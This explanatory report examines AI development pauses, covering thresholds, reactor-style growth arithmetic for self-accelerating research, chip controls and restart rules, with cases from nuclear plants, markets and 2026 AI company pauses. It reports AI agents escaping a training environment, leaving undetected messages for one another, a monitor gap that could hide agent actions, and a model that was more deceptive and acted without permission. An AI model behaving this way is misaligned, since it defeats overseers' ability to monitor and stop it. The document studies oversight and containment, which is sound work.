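| US stock-exchange circuit breaker | The exchanges | The SEC | Comment |
| Anthropic's policy | Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Its board, after consulting an independent trust | Read the new version and a list of changes |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI staff | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee | Read the new version |

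Fort Calhoun's operator had to justify its higher setpoint to the NRC. An exchange that wants a different threshold has to file the new wording with the SEC, which normally publishes it for comment before deciding.

Outside approval is a reliable check only if the approver is independent. The Soviet Union had a nuclear regulator, but INSAG found that it was not independent and could not resist pressure for production. The Chernobyl reactor had been approved even though its design violated many of the country's own safety requirements.

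Stelling and colleagues point out that California can now fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the fine may encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic also meets such legal requirements through a separate document, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy might not lead to a fine.

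A regulator could let a company tighten a threshold at any time, since that would rarely endanger anyone, but require outside approval to loosen it. If no outside body had the authority to approve changes, a six-month delay before a looser threshold took effect could at least prevent a company from rewriting the rule for a model it was about to finish. Members of Congress have a similar conflict of interest because they set their own pay, so the US Constitution delays any change until after the next election to the House of Representatives.

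## Whether a stop acts fast enough on a self-accelerating process

A rule that nobody disables, games or rewrites can still act too late. The risk is greatest when a process accelerates itself, because each day of delay matters more than the one before. A nuclear chain reaction is the best-understood process of this kind. Engineers can stop it in seconds, but only because a small fraction of the neutrons are released late, which slows the reaction's growth enough for control rods to act.

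### Why a reactor grows slowly enough to stop

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which may split other nuclei. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. Power stays level if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

At k = 1.001, each generation of fissions is only 0.1% larger than the last. But in a water-cooled reactor, a generation can take as little as 0.0001 seconds. The time in which power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) is that lifetime divided by the amount by which k exceeds 1:

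0.0001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.1 seconds

Reactor power would rise about 22,000-fold in one second, but control rods take a few seconds to enter the core, so no mechanical shutdown system could act in time.

Real reactors are much slower because some neutrons arrive late. About 99.35% of the neutrons from uranium-235 are *prompt neutrons*, which appear the moment a nucleus splits. The other 0.65% are *delayed neutrons*, which the fragments release an average of about 13 seconds later. At k = 1.001, the prompt neutrons alone give a factor of 1.001 × 0.9935, or about 0.994, so the chain would die out without delayed neutrons. The reaction can grow only as the delayed neutrons arrive, so power takes about a minute to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). If the control rods take three seconds to go in, power rises by about 5% in that time.

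Delayed neutrons no longer limit the speed of growth once k exceeds about 1.0065, because prompt neutrons can then sustain the growth on their own. Designers therefore limit how far and how fast k can rise, and choose fuel that absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, which slows a surge before the control rods are in place. Physicists discovered delayed neutrons in 1939, three years before the first reactor ran, so designers knew how fast power would grow and could make the stop faster. Engineers can use the same growth law to calculate how rapid a rise a rate trip must respond to. Chernobyl's designers lost this advantage by using control rods that moved slowly and at first strengthened the reaction.

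### Whether AI research has a similar law

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a counterpart of the multiplication factor for AI research:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives review, experiments and training and reaches the next model. Sigma (σ) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect fades.

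Suppose an improvement could make later research 12% more productive, half of that gain is realized, and the remaining problems are 5% harder. R is then 0.5 × 12 ÷ 5, or 1.2. If human review becomes a bottleneck and only a third of the gain is realized, R falls to 0.8.

The delay before an improvement yields a better research tool limits how fast the feedback can grow, much as delayed neutrons limit how fast a reactor's power can rise. In Burtsev's model, even with extra staff and chips, the amplified part takes at least the cycle length divided by the natural logarithm of R to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). With R at 1.2 and a two-month cycle, that minimum is 11 months. Adding a 90-day wait between models, as Amodei proposes, would raise it to about 27 months.

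Amodei's wait works more like a larger share of delayed neutrons than like the control rod he compares it to. It slows the process but leaves R unchanged, whereas a control rod lowers the multiplication factor. To lower R, a company would have to keep its models out of some research work altogether.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also finds that the time around the loop matters a great deal. AI capabilities cannot grow towards infinity at a fixed date, as some economic models allow, unless that time rapidly approaches zero. A compulsory wait in each loop would therefore rule out this most extreme kind of growth. But it might not prevent other growth Ord describes, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

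Reactor operators can determine k from how quickly the power changes. Nobody has measured R for AI research, and the speed of progress doesn't reliably indicate it. A company that spends heavily can progress quickly even with R below 1, and its pace may not visibly change when R first passes 1. A trigger based on pace, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, could therefore stop a company needlessly or stop it late.

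Companies also learn from each other. Burtsev shows that a group of companies can be above the critical value when none of them is above it alone. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's discoveries, the pair has an R of 1.1. A regulator who tested each company separately would find both below the critical value.

### How strong the feedback is now

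*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to estimate the strength of the feedback. It examines whether the acceleration is *self-sustaining*, meaning AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stopped growing.

In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

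- The return to research is how fast training methods improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1.
- An e-fold improvement in methods adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The third number is how much each extra point adds to research effort, which nobody has measured well.

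The acceleration is self-sustaining if the third number is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than that.

To roughly estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Early studies found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

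That is only partly reassuring, because 9% is already about 60% of the critical value. A reactor with k below 1 still multiplies the neutrons it receives from an outside source, and AI research has outside inputs too, because companies keep adding chips and staff. If the loop stayed at 60% and those inputs kept growing steadily, the same equations imply that training methods would eventually improve 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as with no feedback. Research could therefore pass a threshold of twofold acceleration without becoming self-sustaining.

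The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. Anthropic's staff later estimated a twelvefold gain. If the gain rose from fourfold to twelvefold within seven points, it grew by about 17% per point, which is above the critical value. Such estimates are weak evidence, but the calculation shows how little it would take to change the conclusion. In a note from METR (2026), two of the nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

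Other signs suggest AI contributes more than it used to. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. At Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

### The case against a runaway acceleration

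Sceptics think that the acceleration will be limited by something AI cannot speed up. Experiments need chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. Some new methods also help only in larger training runs, so a company with better ideas may need more chips to benefit from them. Good training data may run short too.

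AI is also likely to improve some parts of the work much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two kinds of computation that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by 45%, and even making it free would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts" that stall when the less improved part becomes the bottleneck. The weakness METR found on tasks a computer can't check could cause a similar stall.

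Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* calls it very unlikely that AI will raise the speed of research from twice the normal pace to 100 times within a few years, counting the time experiments take. It reports no sign that language models are following the path of AlphaGo, which became better than any human at the board game Go through reinforcement learning. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. He attributes the apparent acceleration in AI companies' revenue to Anthropic, whose growth may slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. Naam's objection that METR's chart misrepresents what AI can do in practice is another reason to doubt a rapid acceleration.

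These arguments convincingly counter the idea that research will speed up without limit, but they are less helpful in deciding how quickly a stop must act. A spurt that stalls after a year could still produce several generations of models before anyone responded.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposing case. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the paper's analysis if automation advances fast enough. The result depends on full automation of software research, which sceptics doubt will happen soon. It doesn't contradict the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, who also include Halperin, because that estimate describes the present.

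### How long it takes to decide on a stop

METR's time horizon is easier to track than R. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes a rise from about 30 seconds with GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. That is ten and a half doublings in just under four years. Estimates of the doubling time vary with the period measured.

| Period | Doubling time of the time horizon | Source |
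|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | About 7 months | METR |
| 2022–2026 | About 4 months | Calculated from Clark's figures |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | METR, January 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | METR, January 2026 |
| Latest estimate | 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 |

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its public chart on 8 May. Over two months, the best models' time horizon grows by a factor of 1.2 at the slowest rate in the table and 1.6 at the fastest.

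A real trigger would involve further delays. Suppose METR tests the best models every three months and publishes the results two months later. Suppose a company or regulator then takes another month to decide, roughly as long as the 25 days OpenAI needed to get from suspecting that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity to saying so. The stop would begin up to six months after a model crossed the threshold. By that time, the best models' time horizon would be 1.8 times as long at the slowest rate in the table and four times as long at the fastest, whereas a reactor's power grows by about 5% while the rods go in.

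Carrying out the stop takes hardly any of this time. Even OpenAI's muddled shutdown in September took only two and a half hours. A faster off switch would save almost no time, while testing often and deciding in advance could save months. Companies see their own test results long before the public does, so they could also act sooner than an outside body that waits for a published score.

The growth law is also uncertain. Clark reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR did not think it unreasonable to expect a time horizon of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR's November figure of about 40 hours is more than one doubling below that, and the next forecast could be too low instead.

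Tests also become obsolete quickly. Anthropic describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score 15 months later. A government that took a year to write such a test into law would have only a few months to use it before AI systems neared the maximum score.

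### Setting the threshold by the time that remains

Arms-control negotiators have allowed for slow responses by choosing thresholds based on how much time they leave to respond. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed for a *breakout time* of at least one year, the time Iran would have needed to produce enough material for a bomb if it broke the agreement. Inspectors would probably have noticed within weeks, leaving other governments months to act.

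The agreement limited Iran to uranium with 3.67% of the type that splits easily, although a bomb usually needs about 90%. The margin is smaller than it looks because most of the work comes early. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are the type that splits easily. To reach 3.67%, a plant has to remove about 810 of the others. At 20% it has removed 965, and it needs to remove only 27 more to reach 90%. A limit of 20% would therefore leave very little time before a plant could reach 90%, even though the two figures sound far apart.

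The effect could be stronger for AI, since better models also speed up the remaining work. Suppose a dangerous capability is five equal steps away, the first step takes 12 months, and each later step takes two thirds as long as the one before.

| Threshold placed after | Time left before the danger |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 19 months |
| Step 2 | 11 months |
| Step 3 | 6 months |
| Step 4 | 2 months |

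If people need six months to notice and respond, a threshold after the third step is slightly too late, although that is only three fifths of the way to the danger. Without acceleration, each step would take a year, and even a threshold after the fourth would leave enough time.

Supporters of this approach have suggested a breakout time of two to three years for AI, so that at least one year remains if the estimate is badly wrong. This might put the threshold below existing models, which companies would then have to give up. Governments could also lengthen the breakout time by limiting how many chips any one organisation can hold, which would allow a higher threshold for models.

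A late pause may even do harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that pauses for 12 months while its current model continues to pose some risk. A pause at the start, when that model is fairly safe, adds 0.03 to the measure of accumulated risk and later avoids 0.20. The benefit shrinks as the company's models become more dangerous, and a pause that begins after about month 13 increases total risk. These numbers come from one invented scenario, and the result assumes that risk rises only in proportion to the speed of development. If it rises faster than that, a company that hurries to catch up could add to the risk even after an early pause.

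### What a stop leaves behind

A reactor's fuel still gives off heat equal to about 6% of full power just after a trip. This falls to 1.5% after an hour and about 0.5% after a day, which is around 15 megawatts in a large reactor. Operators know how much heat to expect, and it only decreases.

Models that have already been trained remain after AI training stops, and they are much easier to run than to create. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and normal training spreads many copies across different machines. A company that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to others that every copy was gone.

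If a pause stops only training, a model that is good enough at AI research could also keep looking for better training methods. Part of the feedback loop would continue, and any methods the model found would be ready when training resumed. OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face break-in came closer to interrupting the loop, because it stopped research jobs that could run code.

Known methods also remain, and better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the reduction has been between threefold and 60-fold a year. After two years at the lowest rate, a training run that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 11,000. At the highest rate, it would take fewer than 30, too few to find by looking for large data centres. These rates come from a period of unrestricted research, so they should fall if a pause also covers research.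 Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would need to restrict research, and that such restrictions would be hard to enforce.

Chips may also keep accumulating during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that computing power keeps growing, so the company can make up some of the lost progress afterwards. It also cites the AI Futures Project's warning that chips left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended.

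Finally, rivals outside the rule can carry on. Trading halts have the same problem when they don't cover every market. When China's circuit breaker closed its stock market in January 2016, futures on Chinese shares continued to trade in Singapore, so investors could still sell there instead of pausing to think. But trading in Singapore did not make the next day's trading any faster, and the Chinese exchanges could reopen without having fallen behind a competitor. By contrast, an AI company that is three months ahead and stops alone for six months will restart about three months behind.

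A stop by one company still has some effect on its rivals, because they lose the discoveries it would have made. In the example of two companies with an R of 1.1 between them, stopping one would bring the other back to 0.7. The effect is smaller in a larger group. If five companies each have 0.7 from their own work and gain 0.1 from each of the other four, stopping one lowers the group's R only from 1.1 to 1.0.

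### Stopping the chips

The most direct way to make a trigger act on everyone is to control the chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Barnett describes a system in which governments move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, where equipment checks for prohibited training runs. If governments did not trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm they are off.

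Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest building the stop into the hardware. A large group of chips could shut down automatically when a training run passed a set amount of computing. Under *offline licensing*, a chip would need a new licence after a limited amount of computing, so a regulator could stop it by not renewing the licence. Many reactors use the same principle, with electromagnets holding up control rods that drop if the power fails. However, the hardware for AI is not ready, and chips already in use would lack it.

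A proposal from October 2026 would make a stop last by replacing the chips. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, two of its more than two dozen authors, explained it to Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train advanced models and instead make *inference-only chips*, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. The pause would last about ten years, and the plan assumes that the United States and China both want one if each can check on the other.

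This would be a poor emergency stop because replacing the existing chips would take years, and inspectors would have to watch them in the meantime with tools that researchers are still developing. But training runs are large enough that inspectors would have a good chance of noticing a violation. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. Even a slow regulator could stop a run of that length before it finished if the monitoring was already in place.

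That condition may matter more than the exact threshold. Barnett argues that nobody can identify the point after which governments could no longer stop AI development, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. He therefore recommends that governments start tracking chips and developing the monitoring now, neither of which requires anyone to stop work. A false alarm would do much less harm at this stage than during a pause. If governments wait for the trigger, the time needed to find the chips and install the monitors will be added to the six months it may take to notice the danger and decide.

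## Who decides to restart, and on what evidence

The people who end a pause may know no more about the danger than they did when it began. Restart rules differ on whether anyone must find the cause of the stop, whether anything must be repaired first, and who gives permission. After a reactor trip, engineers have to find and correct the cause, and a manager has to approve the restart. A stock exchange reopens after a set time, regardless of why prices fell. Biologists and drilling companies mostly resumed work once new safety rules had been written. AI companies have so far decided for themselves when to resume.

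### Two failed trips at Salem

American plants have had formal restart reviews since 1983, when the Salem plant in New Jersey restarted a reactor whose automatic trip was broken. Electromagnets hold up the reactor's control rods, and the rods drop if either of two circuit breakers opens and cuts the magnets' power. An automatic trip opens the breakers with a small spring-loaded device, and a manual trip also uses a second, separate device.

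On 22 February 1983, the water level in a steam generator at Unit 1 fell too low and the protection system signalled a trip, but neither breaker opened. An operator happened to trip the reactor by hand at almost the same moment, so the rods dropped and the staff thought the automatic system had worked. They restarted the reactor, and on 25 February the breakers failed again. This time about 30 seconds passed before an operator tripped it.

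A computer printed the sequence of events on 22 February, but nobody read the printout closely. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) reports that the staff discovered the first failure only on 26 February, when NRC inspectors asked questions and the staff reviewed the printout again. The plant looked into every trip but had no set procedure for doing so. In effect, the reactor had restarted by default, because it seemed normal and nobody was required to show that it was.

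When a breaker stuck at Unit 2 in January, workers blamed dirt and corrosion, and they cleaned and lubricated the breakers in both units. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* says they used an unapproved lubricant that may have made the breakers stick. Both Unit 1 breakers worked properly on 20 February but failed two days later.

NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to wear from improper maintenance. NRC staff could not be certain of the cause, because someone had lubricated the failed devices after the second event and nobody could make them stick again. The staff still decided they knew the cause well enough for a restart.

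The plant's owner installed new devices. Each had to work 25 times in a row at the manufacturer and ten more times after installation. A device that fails 8% of the time would still pass all 35 tests about once in 20 attempts. The NRC wanted a longer test, and asked the owner to justify any version with fewer than 2,000 operations. A device that passed 2,000 would very probably fail less than 0.15% of the time. The NRC let the plant restart before this test was finished, since it would take until October, but required checks before every startup and at regular intervals afterwards.

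Unit 1 was still shut on 11 April, more than six weeks after the second failure. The NRC later wrote that its commissioners had examined the events themselves before allowing the restart.

### What a reactor's staff must show

In July 1983 the NRC sent all the country's nuclear plants *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, usually known as Generic Letter 83-28. (ATWS is the industry's term for a reactor failing to trip when it should.) The NRC asked each plant to show how it would ensure that the causes of an unplanned shutdown "are fully understood prior to plant restart". This was a stricter standard than the NRC had just applied to Salem.

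NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* sets out what the staff should establish before a restart:

- They know the root cause of the trip and the order of events.
- They have taken short-term action to correct the cause.
- The main safety systems responded within their limits.
- The review has not uncovered a new safety concern, such as a fault that occurs much more often than expected.

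A manager who holds or has held a senior operator's licence carries out the review with an engineer trained to analyse how the plant behaves in abnormal conditions. If either objects to a restart, or if any of the four conditions is unmet, the reactor stays off until a separate committee at the plant has reviewed the trip. The staff must also preserve the physical evidence, which would have made the Salem investigation much easier.

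Under Salem's 1983 procedure, the operations manager had the final say on a restart, unless the cause of the trip was unclear or equipment might have malfunctioned, in which case the general manager decided. American plants still work roughly this way. The company's managers approve a restart after an ordinary trip, but federal regulations require the NRC's permission if the reactor has passed a safety limit. The managers work for a company that loses money every day the reactor is off, so it matters that the reviewing engineer can block a restart without first having to persuade them.

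### Restarting by the clock

After a 15-minute halt on the American stock market, trading resumes without anyone having to find out why prices fell or any official having to sign off. The same is true after a fall deep enough to close the market for the day, when trading reopens as usual the next morning.

The exchange has to find a new price for each stock, which it does through a *reopening auction*. Suppose a stock traded at $50 before the halt, and its owners now want to sell 1,000 shares at any price. Buyers offer to take 400 at $50, another 300 at $48 and another 300 at $46. The exchange sets the price at $46, the highest price at which all 1,000 shares can be sold, and every trade in the auction is at that price.

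These auctions worked badly on 24 August 2015, the day of the 1,300 halts in individual securities. NYSE Arca, which listed most of the affected funds, did not let the reopening price move far from the last one. In the example, if the price could not go below $49, only 400 shares would sell. The orders to sell the other 600 could then push the price down to its limit as soon as ordinary trading resumed, causing another halt. Trading in some funds stopped and restarted many times that morning. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about a quarter at one point, far more than the index.

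Since 2017, an exchange that cannot match the waiting orders within the permitted price range has had to extend the halt by five minutes and widen the range, repeatedly if necessary. Other exchanges have to wait until it reopens. Restarting therefore no longer depends only on elapsed time, but the only added condition is that trading can resume in an orderly way.

When the trading system itself is damaged, people decide when trading resumes, rather than a timer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American stock exchanges stayed closed for four trading days, and traders tested their connections over the weekend before the market reopened.

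### How the moratoria ended

Organisers of a moratorium usually know why they want to stop but have a much vaguer idea of what would let them restart.

| Moratorium | Condition for ending it, as stated at the start | What ended it | What did not resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or a way to contain them | Scientists agreed on safety rules | A few of the most dangerous experiments, for some years |
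| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Six months | The government lifted it early, after issuing new safety rules | Little, though a few rigs left the Gulf of Mexico |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012–13 | 60 days | The researchers' own statement | Little; US-funded work waited for new funding rules |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | A new federal policy, with no fixed date | A policy of reviewing each project | Some projects, though the number is not public |

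Berg's 1974 letter asked scientists to wait until they understood the hazards better or could prevent the organisms from spreading, but it did not say how to do either. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and decided to match each type of experiment to a level of containment. Some experiments required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Nobody had shown that the experiments were safe, but an escape would now do less harm. The scientists kept a few experiments off limits, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous germs. The NIH issued formal rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as no harm appeared.

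The bird flu researchers had set only a time limit for their pause, but did not resume when it expired. In January 2013, 40 of them announced that they would restart in countries whose governments had settled the conditions for the work. They had paused to allow time for public discussion and for governments to review their rules, and they judged that enough time had passed. This was the weakest of these endings because the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided when the pause had achieved its aims.

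The American funding pause of 2014 ended with more outside control. The government commissioned a study of the research's risks and benefits, took advice from a biosecurity board and set up a panel to review each proposal that might create a dangerous new pathogen. By early 2019, the panel had cleared two bird flu projects, one from each of the laboratories whose work had caused the alarm in 2011. The panel met in private, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the other paused projects scientists dropped or redesigned.

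The drilling moratorium was the only one of the four that industry fought in court. In May 2010 the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. Companies that supplied the rigs sued, and in June a federal judge blocked the moratorium. He found that the department had not justified treating every deepwater rig as dangerous because one had failed. The department's report had also wrongly implied that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium.

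The department issued a second suspension on 12 July, to run until 30 November. This time it gave fuller reasons, defined the ban by type of equipment instead of water depth, and listed what would justify ending it early: safer drilling, a way to contain a blowout in deep water, and enough equipment to clean up a spill. The department lifted the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early, after issuing rules that required engineers to certify well designs and outside specialists to check blowout preventers. The ban ended before the presidential commission on the disaster published the official account of its cause in January 2011.

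The department approved the first well of the kind it had suspended on 28 February 2011, four and a half months after lifting the ban. Companies had to wait because each one had to show that it could contain a blowout, and the equipment for this, which nobody had built before the disaster, was not available at first.

### The AI restarts of 2026

OpenAI stated its conditions without giving any measurements. On 18 August it wrote that its largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It started the run ten days later, but it had not said how much evidence it needed, so outsiders could not tell whether it had gathered enough. OpenAI restarted its other research job by job, which was more convincing, and gave priority to moving safety and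 alignment work to the new, more secure systems.

After the September escape, OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It restricted internet access and had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of the research environment. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed on 1 October. It wrote afterwards that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity". This statement does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that monitoring would detect.

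This restart would pass much of a reactor's post-trip review, since OpenAI knew how the agent had got out and had repaired the fault. But OpenAI also approved its own restart, and the public learned the details only on 23 October, from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The day before, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in a separate review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both groups it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

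OpenAI has also made it harder for a job to start without permission. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service called Control Room, which the company announced in November. Before a model in a research job produces any output, the software running it checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If staff or an automated monitor have stopped the job, the block takes effect within 35 seconds. In September, staff needed about two and a half hours to stop a job. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research stops until it works again. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.

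### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. For example, a developer might argue that a training run cannot do damage outside the company because the model cannot leave its test environment, monitors would notice if it did, and staff could stop it in time. Each of these three claims needs its own tests, and a reviewer can challenge the weakest one.

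On 28 September, with its training still paused, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes models harder to predict. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some suggested contents. Developers should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if the rate exceeds a set level. They should keep uneditable records of what agents did. A serious alert should page someone and pause the run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside the company, where it might help build its successor.

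Offshore oil provides a good precedent for safety cases. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain required every platform's operator to submit one and have the regulator accept it before the platform could operate. A bad precedent is the British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that a long record of safe flying meant the aircraft was safe. An AI company that writes a safety case while an expensive run is on hold will be similarly tempted to assume that the run is safe.

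OpenAI decides whether a run continues, and it doesn't need anyone outside the company to accept its safety cases. It wrote in November that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" by its Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose task is to report what they find. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish its conclusions, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the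 choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### Where the pauses stand in December 2026

| What stopped | Stated condition for restarting | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards | Began on 28 August |
| Training and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | Resumed on 1 October |
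| The OpenAI model that reached an outside chatbot | None | Abandoned |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None | Cancelled |
| Initial training of Anthropic's next model | Satisfactory progress on security by January | Still on hold |

*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra had been more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. Although the release was cancelled, OpenAI still hoped to train the same base model further and build later models from it.

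Anthropic's pause combines a date with a condition, since Amodei will extend it beyond January if he is not satisfied with the progress on security. UA.News reports that the company has moved sensitive training to isolated computers, dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun replacing outside software with its own. These are real improvements, but Anthropic has not said which of them it must finish before the pause ends, and a large training run will be waiting to start in January.

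### A pause that cannot end, and one that ends by default

The American suspension of gain-of-function research in May 2025 became open-ended because of a missed deadline, without any new finding about the danger. Japan had a similar but longer problem after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Of the 54 reactors it had before the accident, only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024, because each needed approval under new rules and, in practice, the consent of local politicians, and some also faced lawsuits. Many of the others will never run again. Meanwhile, the country burned more imported gas and coal.

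A company that fears an AI pause of this kind has a strong reason to argue that the trigger has not been met. A guaranteed end makes a pause easier to accept, but the danger may outlast it. In June, OpenAI's agents were already leaving messages for one another, undetected. If another alarm had triggered a 14-day pause then, work would have resumed on schedule with the fault still undiscovered, as it did at Salem.

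Which risk to accept should probably depend on why the work stopped. If a noisy measure of research speed has passed its limit and an investigation finds nothing wrong, a fixed end is reasonable, because otherwise the company would have to prove that no danger exists. If a model has escaped or a protection has failed, the work should stay stopped until someone has shown that the repair holds. Similarly, under American reactor rules, a plant's managers can approve a restart after an ordinary trip but need the NRC's permission after a breach of a safety limit. To keep a pause after an escape or failed protection from lasting forever, whoever controls the restart could be required to publish, by a fixed date, exactly what evidence is still missing. The second drilling suspension came close to this.

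A pause in self-accelerating research may involve no fault to repair, so the restart condition would have to concern the people overseeing the work. A company might have to show, for instance, that its reviewers can find deliberately planted errors in the models' research at the new pace. That evidence would soon be out of date because a training run changes the model every day, whereas a breaker that passes its tests in March is much the same in April. Permission to continue would therefore have to expire, and the company would have to provide new evidence to renew it. Altman and Brockman's plan for proof of safeguards at each capability threshold would work this way, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they leave open who would enforce it.
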